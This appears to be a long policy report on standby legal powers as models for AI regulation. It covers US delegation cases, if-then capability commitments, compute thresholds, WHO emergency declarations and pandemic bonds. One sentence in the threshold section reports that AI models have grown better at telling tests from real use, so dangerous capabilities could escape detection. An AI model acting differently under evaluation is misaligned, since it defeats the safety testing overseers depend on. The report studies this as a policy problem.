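# Standby legal powers in other fields as models for AI triggers

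## What a standby authority is and why it is proposed for AI

A standby authority is a legal power that a legislature enacts in advance but that stays unused until a stated condition or an official's finding activates it. Governments keep such powers for pandemics, bank failures, nuclear accidents, wars and oil shortages, and stock exchanges have similar rules for price collapses. Since 2023, researchers, lawyers and AI companies have proposed the same approach for artificial intelligence. Developers would have light duties for now, and heavier ones once their models reached a defined level of capability or risk.

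A standby authority is meant for a legislature that expects a danger but does not know when it will come. If the legislature regulates at once, it may burden an industry to prevent a harm that never arrives or arrives in another form. If it waits for proof, it may end up drafting a bill in the middle of the disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" of AI: early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. With a standby authority, the legislature decides in advance what the state may do and leaves open only whether the time has come to do it. That can be easy or very hard to judge, depending on what officials have to look for.

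### Five elements and four failures

Suppose a county adopts a rule that the police must clear the riverside streets when the county engineer finds that the water at the upstream gauge has reached five metres. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the county council renews it. The water level is the indicator, the fact to watch, and five metres is the threshold. Together they make up the trigger. The engineer decides whether the condition holds. Clearing the streets is the consequence, and the 72-hour limit is the ending. Every standby authority needs an answer on these five points, though a drafter may leave one vague or omit it.

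The county's trigger is discretionary, because nothing happens until an official finds the condition met. If the county had instead wired the gauge to a road barrier that drops when the water reaches five metres, the trigger would be automatic, because the consequence would follow without anyone deciding. The difference is more a matter of degree than it first appears. An engineer who reads a number off a gauge has little to decide. If the rule said "when serious flooding is likely", the engineer would have to weigh forecasts, shopkeepers' losses and perhaps the mayor's reaction. Even the automatic barrier would depend on people to choose the five-metre threshold and keep the gauge working.

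Such a rule can fail in four ways. A missed activation means the streets flood and no order comes. A late activation comes when water is already over the road. A false activation empties the streets when the river doesn't flood. A lingering activation keeps the streets closed after the river has fallen, perhaps because council members find renewing the order safer than answering for a reopening.

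Moving the threshold trades some of these failures for others. Take 100 occasions on which the river rose, ten of which put water in the riverside streets. The upstream gauge is only a rough guide to what happens in the town, so some harmless rises read higher than some real floods. The figures might run like this:

| Threshold | Floods caught | Floods missed | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
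| 5 metres | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 metres | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 metres | 10 | 0 | 48 |

Lowering the threshold from five metres to four catches three more floods but adds 16 needless clearances. That is worthwhile if a missed flood does more than about five times as much harm as a needless clearance (16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3). Lowering it again to three metres catches one more flood and adds 30 needless clearances, which is worthwhile only if a missed flood does more than thirty times as much harm. A lower threshold also gives earlier warning, so fewer activations come too late. But if police clear the streets 58 times for ten floods, some residents will soon refuse to leave. Only a better indicator, such as a second gauge nearer the town, can reduce missed floods and needless clearances at the same time.

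### The legal basis in the United States

In the United States, a law of this kind raises a constitutional question because Article I gives the federal legislative power to Congress. If a statute has no effect until the president makes an announcement, the president may seem to be making the law. The Supreme Court first rejected that view in 1813, in a dispute over a ship's cargo.

A statute of 1809 banned imports from Britain and France, whose edicts interfered with neutral American trade. It expired on 1 May 1810, and Congress passed a replacement the same day. If the president proclaimed that one country had withdrawn its edicts and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the other. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not follow, so the ban on its goods revived on 2 February 1811, and officials in New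 Orleans seized the cargo of the brig *Aurora*, which had sailed from Liverpool in December. The owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a proclamation the force of law. The opposing lawyer replied that Congress had only prescribed what should count as evidence of a fact. In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the Court dealt with the point in hardly more than a sentence, seeing no reason why Congress should not revive an act "either expressly or conditionally".

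The background to the case includes an early mistaken finding by the president. In April 1809, relying on an arrangement with the British envoy, Erskine, he proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts, and this proclamation lifted the ban on British trade. The British government then disavowed the arrangement, and the president had to revoke the proclamation.

The US Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If the president judged an exporting country's duties on American goods "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend free entry for that country, and rates already set in the act then applied. The Court held that Congress had legislated by tying the suspension to "a named contingency", and that the president was a "mere agent" who ascertained whether it had occurred.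 It listed similar trade statutes going back to 1794. Justice Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Fuller, disagreed on this point because he thought the section handed over legislative power. His objection has some force, because the president chose how long the suspension would last, and deciding whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes judgement, more like deciding whether serious flooding is likely than reading five metres on a gauge.

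The Supreme Court openly allowed for executive judgement in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 let the president adjust duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad, by no more than 50 percent and only after an investigation by the Tariff Commission. President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the most the act allowed. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may let an executive decide when a law takes effect if the timing depends on future conditions. He held that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

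The intelligible-principle test still governs. In June 2025 the Court upheld, six to three, the way the Federal Communications Commission collects universal-service contributions from telephone carriers, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The majority declined to revisit the test, the regulation blog Notice & Comment reported. But a valid trigger does not authorize every action that follows it. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) expects that ruling to matter well beyond trade. Congress therefore has wide room to make powers over AI conditional, and good reason to specify those powers.

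### The proposals for AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the best-known version in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the model is delayed if they are not. A company can adopt one voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

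Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The triggering capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

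The indicator is weaker than the county's gauge. Nobody can measure this capability directly, because the experiment would have novices release real weapons. Testers instead use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, most often in 2024, simple question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry. A model may also do better with different prompts or extra tools than it did in the test. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests show the capability is near. This amounts to a lower threshold in the flood table, and it causes more false activations. His example also has no rule for lifting the safeguards. He does discuss one exit, an "escape clause" that lets a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments is close to building more capable models. The clause depends on competition, so a company could invoke it while the danger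 is as great as ever.

A commitment to act if AI reaches a given capability has political appeal because people can support it without agreeing on when, or whether, that will happen. Someone who expects the capability within a year can support the commitment and expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come can expect to pay for little beyond some testing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such commitments settle who acts and how without requiring a forecast of when. They add that governments need to know who will act, and with what authority, well before the threshold is reached.

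In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany argues for putting that authority in statutes. He objects that voluntary pledges do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. He wants legislatures to pass contingent laws now, few of which would take effect at once. Some would depend on the effects of AI, and might extend unemployment benefits if job losses mounted or improve sick leave if jobs grew. Others would depend on the models themselves, through sliding scales that tighten as models improve or through hard triggers, such as a ban on training on material about human behavioural weaknesses once models reached a set benchmark. Skladany argues that such laws let lawmakers act before a problem grows too large to stop, make them think through several futures, and tell companies in advance what rules to expect.

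The employment part of this scheme is easier to build, because governments already publish employment figures, though they would struggle to say which job losses AI had caused. Skladany leaves lawmakers and their advisers to choose the benchmarks for the models. His promise of stability is also in tension with his statement that legislators could amend the triggers whenever technology or society changed.

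### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Drafters have two main options for the benchmark. A capability threshold is a defined level of what a model can do, such as Karnofsky's tripwire. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The AI Act is one of several laws that now contain thresholds.

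Training compute is an early, indirect measure of what an AI model can do. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and computation is far easier to measure than a dangerous capability such as helping someone carry out a poisoning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute as a proxy for capability and risk, with training above a threshold bringing closer scrutiny and testing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an "initial filter", with capability evaluations among the alternative measures.

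Training compute has become a looser proxy for capability because developers now improve models by letting them compute longer when they answer, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold it surveys counts training compute but not inference compute. A model could therefore stay under a threshold and still be among the most capable in use. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that criteria based on a model's characteristics "may quickly become out of date". The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a fixed threshold can also burden models that no longer deserve special attention. It urged California to include a procedure for updating thresholds in its laws, since legislators tend to leave one out.

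### Too early to write down, or too late

Nobody yet knows which capabilities a law should name. During the 2024 debate over California's AI safety bill SB 1047, an article in Transformer called it premature to put particular if-then commitments into law, because too little was known about which capabilities were dangerous, how to test for them and what safeguards would work. Karnofsky agreed at the time that it was probably too early to prescribe them.

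Experience since then has strengthened the objection. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic adopted a policy that matched capability levels with required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that a commitment to pause development backed the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The company switched on the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues write that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape detection before release. The safeguards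 would then not be activated, even though every test had been carried out.

The reply is that legislation may take too long if it begins only when the need appears. Transformer supposed that it might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they browsed the web, wrote and ran code, and carried out long tasks on their own. A bill begun in September 2023 and passed two years later would have been designed for a technology that had since changed. By June 2026 the matter was pressing enough that an order took two AI models offline.

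Both points can be right, because the objection applies to naming capabilities in a statute and much less to preparing powers. *Transformer* preferred a law that requires companies to write if-then commitments and keep them, without dictating the contents. The tariff cases suggest another design, in which the legislature states the principle and the consequence, a standing body investigates, and an official makes the finding. This avoids fixing today's tests in law, but it makes the trigger discretionary, and each use will invite a dispute over whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where similar disputes have blocked coordinated action.

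## The World Health Organization's global health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, has had a discretionary trigger since 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations came into force. Article 12 of the Regulations, which bind nearly every country, lets WHO's Director-General declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The criteria are not numerical. The event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

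### From a local outbreak to a declaration

The process begins in the country where people are falling ill. Its officials ask whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. *Global Public Health Security* explains that countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of these answers.

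This first threshold is low. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied the four questions to 175 disease events and found that 124 called for notification. A panel of experts thought only 46 of the 175 were of international concern. By the experts' standard, at least 78 of the 124 notifications (63 percent) would have been false alarms. WHO can tolerate that many because a notification only starts an assessment.

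*Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the remaining steps as they applied to the first PHEIC, which WHO declared on 25 April 2009. The Director-General assesses the country's information, consults its government and seeks the views of an Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts convened for that event. Under Article 12, if the government agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee what to recommend. If the government and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether an emergency exists. In both cases the Director-General makes the decision, and the affected government has a right to be heard but cannot veto it.

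The main legal consequence of a declaration is a set of temporary recommendations to governments, which are non-binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A declaration does not empower WHO to close an airport or quarantine a traveller. In practice, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, WHO also informs all member countries and the committee starts work. Jee (2020), who sat on the COVID-19 committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of declaring was to alarm countries with weak health systems so that they would prepare promptly.

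A declaration can also hurt the country where the outbreak began, because other governments may stop flights or trade against WHO's advice. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) note in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* that the Director-General has voiced this worry. The people who must judge whether the condition for a declaration holds know it may do this harm, which puts some pressure on them to say no.

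### The record from 2014 to 2022

WHO published its first official notice of Ebola in West Africa on 23 March 2014. The Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, by which time Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had reported cases. It found all three criteria met, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC on 8 August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, according to *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?*. For more than four months nobody had put the question to a committee, so disagreement among members cannot explain the late declaration. A discretionary trigger can fail because no one has to consider using it by a fixed date.

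In the next large Ebola epidemic, which began in 2018 in North Kivu and Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee repeatedly considered whether to recommend declaring a PHEIC and still did so late. It declined at its first three meetings. At the third, in June 2019, it called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that cases in Uganda were international spread, and urged other countries to increase their funding, but it concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. Members doubted that formal recommendations would improve the response, and they debated the unintended consequences of a declaration.

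The committee changed its mind at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2019, more than 11 months into the outbreak and after 2,501 cases and 1,668 deaths. Ebola had reached Goma, a Congolese city of two million people with links to the rest of the country and abroad. Members also thought the outbreak was getting too little attention and wanted the world "to take notice". The committee had been considering both whether an emergency existed and whether announcing one would help. Any sensible adviser would want to consider the second question, but it is not part of the criteria, so outsiders could not easily tell which answer had decided the matter.

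For COVID-19, the committee first met on 22 January 2020 and found the information from China insufficient for a decision. The next day its 15 members split almost evenly and concluded that it was too early to declare a PHEIC, although they accepted that the virus was passing from person to person. They met again on 30 January, after more cases had appeared in other countries, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one. Tedros also called for intermediate levels of alarm, since the committee had been able to answer only yes or no.

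In 2022, mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks, but few patients were severely ill. The committee advised against a declaration at its first meeting and could not reach a consensus at its second, in July. Tedros judged the criteria met and declared a PHEIC. Some scholars describe this as the first time a Director-General overruled a committee, though the committee had not agreed on any advice at the July meeting.

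Ending an emergency has also been a matter of judgement. WHO declared a PHEIC over the spread of polio in 2014, and the polio committee was still issuing statements under it in 2023. The committee had reason to keep it, since eradication was close and complacency could undo decades of work. The COVID-19 emergency looks more like one that was kept too long. At its fourteenth meeting, the COVID-19 committee cited high transmission but also the need to "maintain global attention", which is not one of the three criteria for a PHEIC. Tedros ended that emergency in May 2023.

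### How consistently committees applied the criteria

Two teams have examined the committees' published reasons. Mullen and colleagues collected 66 statements on nine outbreaks, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first weeks of COVID-19. For each statement, they recorded which of the three criteria the committee mentioned, explicitly or implicitly, and the wording it used.

Emergency committees weighed similar facts differently across outbreaks. When the Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016, it mentioned neither the risk of international spread nor the need for a coordinated response. That same year, the yellow fever committee noted a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, yet recommended against a declaration. Committees considered influenza and Zika "extraordinary" partly because of gaps in knowledge. Middle East respiratory syndrome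 (MERS) was caused by a new and poorly understood coronavirus, but its committee never called it extraordinary in ten meetings. The polio committee treated the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as raising the risk of spread, while the MERS committee did not.

The second study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (*BMC Public Health*, 2025), extended the material to 101 statements on ten outbreaks, from April 2009 to November 2023. One member of Michelle Amri's team coded every statement by hand, drawing themes from the texts rather than a preset checklist, and the whole team then agreed on the themes. They found the same inconsistency, followed by some improvement. The mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria substantively, and its statements set out members' disagreements. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards.

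The studies disagree about the first declaration. Mullen and colleagues judge that the 2009 influenza committee found all three criteria met, but Amri and colleagues find no explicit mention in its statement that the event was extraordinary. The difference is understandable because the statement was only 217 words long and Mullen and colleagues accepted implied criteria as well as stated ones. The exact pattern of inconsistency therefore depends partly on who reads the statements.

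Both teams relied on official statements and left out press conferences, and neither had records of the private deliberations, so a committee may have reasoned carefully but explained itself badly. Neither team tested whether the decisions were right, which would require knowing how each outbreak would have gone under a different decision. Poor explanations still do harm, because a government that cannot tell why one outbreak was declared an emergency and another was not has less reason to act on the next declaration.

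### Declared late, or declared and ignored

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency a week after its committee decided it was too early to do so. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come sooner. It was more critical of the response that followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because many governments chose to wait and see after WHO had issued the highest alert the Regulations then provided.

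On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations. Most countries substantially increased their response only then, according to a 2021 review cited in *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025). A quicker committee might have saved the week lost in January, but it could not have made governments use the six weeks after the declaration. WHO had activated its power, so this problem is not one of the four activation failures. The power consisted of advice that governments were free to disregard.

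Zhang and Guo treat the response after 11 March as evidence that the word "pandemic" raised the alarm effectively, but the timing alone is not enough to show this. Italy was already under a national lockdown, and other governments could see its hospitals filling regardless of what WHO called the outbreak.

### The pandemic emergency tier

In June 2024 WHO's member states agreed to amend the Regulations, and since September 2025 there has been a level above the ordinary PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must find that an event is a PHEIC and that a communicable disease is the cause. The disease must also be doing, or be at high risk of doing, three things: spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social and economic disruption. Finally, it must require rapid, fair and stronger international action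 across governments and societies.

Tedros and the COVID-19 committee wanted an alert level below the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Some countries proposed a traffic-light system, and a later draft included an "early action alert" that would have carried non-binding advice, but the negotiators dropped it. Zhang and Guo defend that choice, arguing that WHO already issues early warnings through its outbreak bulletins and that another label would not make governments spend money. Even declaring a PHEIC for mpox did not bring fair access to vaccines.

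Critics respond, with some reason, that the amendments do not solve the old problem. A pandemic emergency must first qualify as a PHEIC, so a committee as divided as the one of January 2020 would face the same yes-or-no question. Amri and colleagues add that the new criterion of wide geographical spread overlaps with the PHEIC criterion of international spread, which committees had already interpreted inconsistently.

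The new level adds little legal force for now. Under the amended Article 13, any PHEIC already requires WHO to assess needs for vaccines, medicines and other health products and to help remove barriers to fair access, and it obliges governments to support that work. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, would attach more to the higher level once it enters into force, including arrangements for sharing pathogens, manufacturing know-how and products.

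### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On Sunday 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. He was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, caused the outbreak. In remarks on 20 May, Tedros explained that he had consulted both countries' health ministers and acted under Article 12 because the need was urgent (WHO, 2026).

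Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, eight in Ituri province and two in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Ituri also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Tedros gave his reasons for each criterion in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He considered the event extraordinary largely because the known cases suggested a much bigger outbreak whose size nobody yet knew. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, at least four health workers had died, and clusters of deaths were appearing across the province. The disease had already crossed a border, since the two patients in Kampala had travelled from Congo, and they had no apparent link to each other. Countries would need to coordinate just to find out how far it had spread.

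The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both findings. Acting before it met had therefore gained about two days, far less than the time already lost. Anderson (2026), in the news site Health Policy Watch, quoted a WHO officer who thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Routine tests could not detect this species, so samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could. Health workers also mistook the early symptoms for malaria or typhoid, and fighting in Ituri had driven out patients and staff.

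US Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused WHO of being "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. Whoever was responsible for the delay, the evidence reached Geneva late, and the decision followed quickly once it arrived. In West Africa, by contrast, WHO had published notice of the outbreak months before it convened a committee.

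Tedros had also advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, arguing that this pushes people towards unmonitored crossings. By 20 May the United States, which had withdrawn from WHO, had barred citizens of Congo and Uganda from entering. On 22 May, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated the advice against refusing entry to travellers from affected countries.

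Confirmed cases in Congo then rose from 51 on 20 May to 5,021 on 16 August, with 2,378 deaths. This made it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). Tedros said that the virus had had "a big head start". By mid-October Kenya had confirmed a case linked to Congo, according to Global Issues' *WHO scales up Ebola readiness in 22 countries across three continents* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces of Congo by 2 December. Health workers were following up 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent, and insecurity was still rising. Tedros had renewed the PHEIC in August and November.

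Comparing the Kivu and 2026 outbreaks cannot isolate the effect of declaring an emergency early. The 2026 epidemic overtook the whole Kivu outbreak within about three months, even though the declaration came after ten confirmed cases, compared with 2,501 cases in Kivu. But responders in Kivu had an effective vaccine, while those in 2026 had none and began with tests that missed the virus. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in 2026 if Tedros had waited through four committee meetings.

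The epidemic shows that a prompt declaration is not enough to contain an outbreak that has already spread undetected. The immediate funding was also modest. Tedros approved another $3.4 million from WHO's emergency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million.

### Expert judgement and political influence

A numerical trigger would probably have done worse than expert judgment in May 2026. A threshold low enough to cover ten confirmed cases would also cover many small outbreaks that local health services can contain. The telling evidence was the high share of positive samples and the deaths of health workers, and it took expertise to see what they implied together. In 2016 the Zika committee was alarmed by an unexplained rise in neurological disorders in places where the virus was circulating, which few drafters would have thought to write into a rule beforehand. The best argument for leaving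 the decision to experts is that new diseases become dangerous in different ways.

The same freedom allows politics to influence decisions. Amri and colleagues cite scholars who argue that factors outside the Regulations clearly drive committees' decisions. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law and a co-author of the study of 66 statements, saw a double standard over mpox. In Devex's *What is a public health emergency*, he pointed out that the disease caused such urgency only when it reached high-income countries, although it had been in Africa for many years and patients there had far higher rates of hospitalisation and death.

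The inconsistent statements fit that charge but do not prove it, because WHO convenes a different committee for each disease, and two groups of experts can read "extraordinary" differently without being pressured. Political influence can also enter before a committee meets, because the affected government supplies much of the evidence and may fear the trade restrictions that follow a declaration. Even the Kivu committee's hesitation is hard to classify, because worrying about how other governments will react is political, but those reactions can keep staff and supplies from reaching patients.

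Mullen and colleagues recommended that committees state, for each criterion, whether an event meets it and on what evidence. Tedros did this on 17 May 2026, so a critic could dispute his inference from 13 samples instead of guessing at his motives. Giving reasons doesn't help when an official never raises the question, as happened in 2014, but a second body that can declare an emergency might. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, now has a separate power to declare a continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a way for African governments to rely less on the WHO's judgement. Having two independent bodies makes a missed emergency less likely, but it also means more false alarms for governments to ignore.

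## Vaccine contracts and pandemic bonds tied to set conditions

A PHEIC brings mostly advice, which governments may ignore. A contract can release money when an alarm is declared or deaths reach a set number, so that nobody has to raise funds once the emergency has begun. Before 2009, many European governments agreed to buy vaccine from manufacturers if an influenza pandemic came. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met certain numerical conditions. The vaccine contracts took effect for a disease milder than the buyers had prepared for. The bonds paid nothing during an Ebola epidemic that killed nearly 2,300 people, and they paid out for COVID-19 almost four months after China first reported the outbreak.

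### Phase 6 and the vaccine contracts

WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) describes the separate six-phase alert scale that WHO had for influenza in 2009. In phases 1 to 3, an animal virus causes at most scattered human cases or small clusters. Phase 4 begins when the virus passes steadily from person to person and causes outbreaks across whole communities. Phase 5 requires such outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and phase 6 requires them in another region as well. The scale measures only how far a virus has spread, so a virus that killed one patient in ten would reach phase 6 under the same conditions as one that killed one in ten thousand.

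WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, 47 days after it declared a PHEIC over the same virus. Director-General Margaret Chan described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Some governments' vaccine contracts still took effect, because they were written to do so at phase 6.

An advance purchase agreement commits a buyer to take a product that is not yet available, even if the need has passed by delivery. *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) explains why both sides sign. A manufacturer hesitates to build capacity for a vaccine that nobody may want, while a government without a contract risks others buying the whole supply. After the bird flu scare of the early 2000s, 16 European Union countries had such agreements. Manufacturers reserved capacity for them and delivered within months.

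By then many people no longer wanted the vaccine. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* notes low uptake in some of the countries that had bought vaccines and antiviral drugs. Britain recorded 457 deaths and spent £1.2 billion on preparing and responding, including about £1 billion on pharmaceuticals, according to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*. An official review by Dame Deirdre Hine found no overreaction, but concluded that the health department should have negotiated a break clause with GlaxoSmithKline so that it could match supply to need. The contract specified a trigger and a consequence but gave the department no good way to end it. Poorer countries had too little vaccine. *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines* recounts that wealthy governments had bought virtually everything the manufacturers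 could make.

It is hard to call this simply a false activation, because the virus had spread between regions, which was all that phase 6 required. But the buyers had prepared for something like a deadly bird flu, and the indicator did not measure severity. Waiting for severity data would also have been risky, since early figures are unreliable and vaccine takes months to make. Thornton and colleagues accept surplus for the sake of security, arguing that in a pandemic too much is generally better than too little. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*, reply that other people bear the loss, because money spent on surplus vaccine is not available for malaria or infant nutrition. A break clause would have partly met both concerns, although manufacturers would presumably have charged for it.

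### The accusations against WHO and the Fineberg review

The declaration brought manufacturers large profits, which *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* puts at £4.5 billion to £6.5 billion from the vaccines alone. Critics pointed out that some of the experts advising WHO, including members of its Emergency Committee, had links to companies that made influenza vaccines or antiviral drugs. They also accused WHO of removing references to severity from its pandemic guidelines in April 2009, weeks before it declared phase 6. WHO denied this, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010).

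A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, examined both accusations and reported in May 2011. WHO gave its members free access to internal documents, including confidential legal ones. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance. It concluded that the formal definition of a pandemic had never depended on severity, though WHO had caused confusion by describing pandemics elsewhere as events with enormous numbers of deaths.

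The committee still criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret during the pandemic and for its weak procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Secrecy may have shielded the members from lobbying, but it also prevented outsiders from checking their interests while the decisions still mattered. The committee also considered the six phases needlessly complex and wanted WHO to measure severity as well as spread.

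The committee's main concern about vaccines was distribution. WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but negotiations over liability and other legal terms slowed deliveries, and the committee urged governments to settle these terms in advance. The committee also recommended a contingency fund for use during a PHEIC. Five years later, the World Bank tried to address the same shortage of ready money with a much more elaborate design.

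### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility because donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. In Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017), Michael Bennett of the Bank estimated that the facility could have raised about $100 million by July 2014. Money on that scale actually began to arrive three months later.

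In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts under which the other party pays if the same conditions are met. Bondholders received interest of 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on the class of bond, according to the World Bank (2017). In return, they could lose some or all of their capital, which the Bank would pass on as grants to the world's poorest countries, which paid nothing for the cover.

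Class A, with $275 million in bonds and swaps, covered influenza and coronaviruses. Class B, with $150 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, and three other diseases. The trigger was automatic and did not depend on WHO declaring anything. A modelling company, AIR Worldwide, compared WHO's published figures with the terms of the contract. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

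| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries belonging to the Bank's two public lending arms |
| Spread | More than one country, with at least 20 deaths in each |
| Confirmation | Confirmed cases above 20 percent of all cases |
| Growth | Cases in those countries rising exponentially, by AIR's calculation |

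Class A required a more severe coronavirus outbreak than Class B and would then pay only 16.67 percent of its value. The facility could therefore pay at most $195.84 million of its nominal $425 million for a coronavirus, with $45.84 million coming from Class A and $150 million from Class B.

### Ebola in Congo: nine times the deaths and no payout

For Ebola, the first instalment was 30 percent of Class B, or $45 million. It was due once confirmed deaths passed 250 and the disease had killed at least 20 people in a second country. Early in the Kivu epidemic of 2018 to 2020, Artemis (2018), a news site about catastrophe bonds, reported that the death toll had reached 296 but there had been no payout.

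The payout stayed at zero. By the time WHO declared a PHEIC in July 2019, the death toll was more than six times the threshold, and it eventually reached nearly 2,300, about nine times the threshold. But only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda. An epidemic that killed 231 people in Congo and 20 in Uganda would have released $45 million if it had met the other conditions. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, added that there may have been deaths in Uganda that nobody recorded. Countries with weak health systems are the least able to produce the confirmed figures that such a trigger requires.

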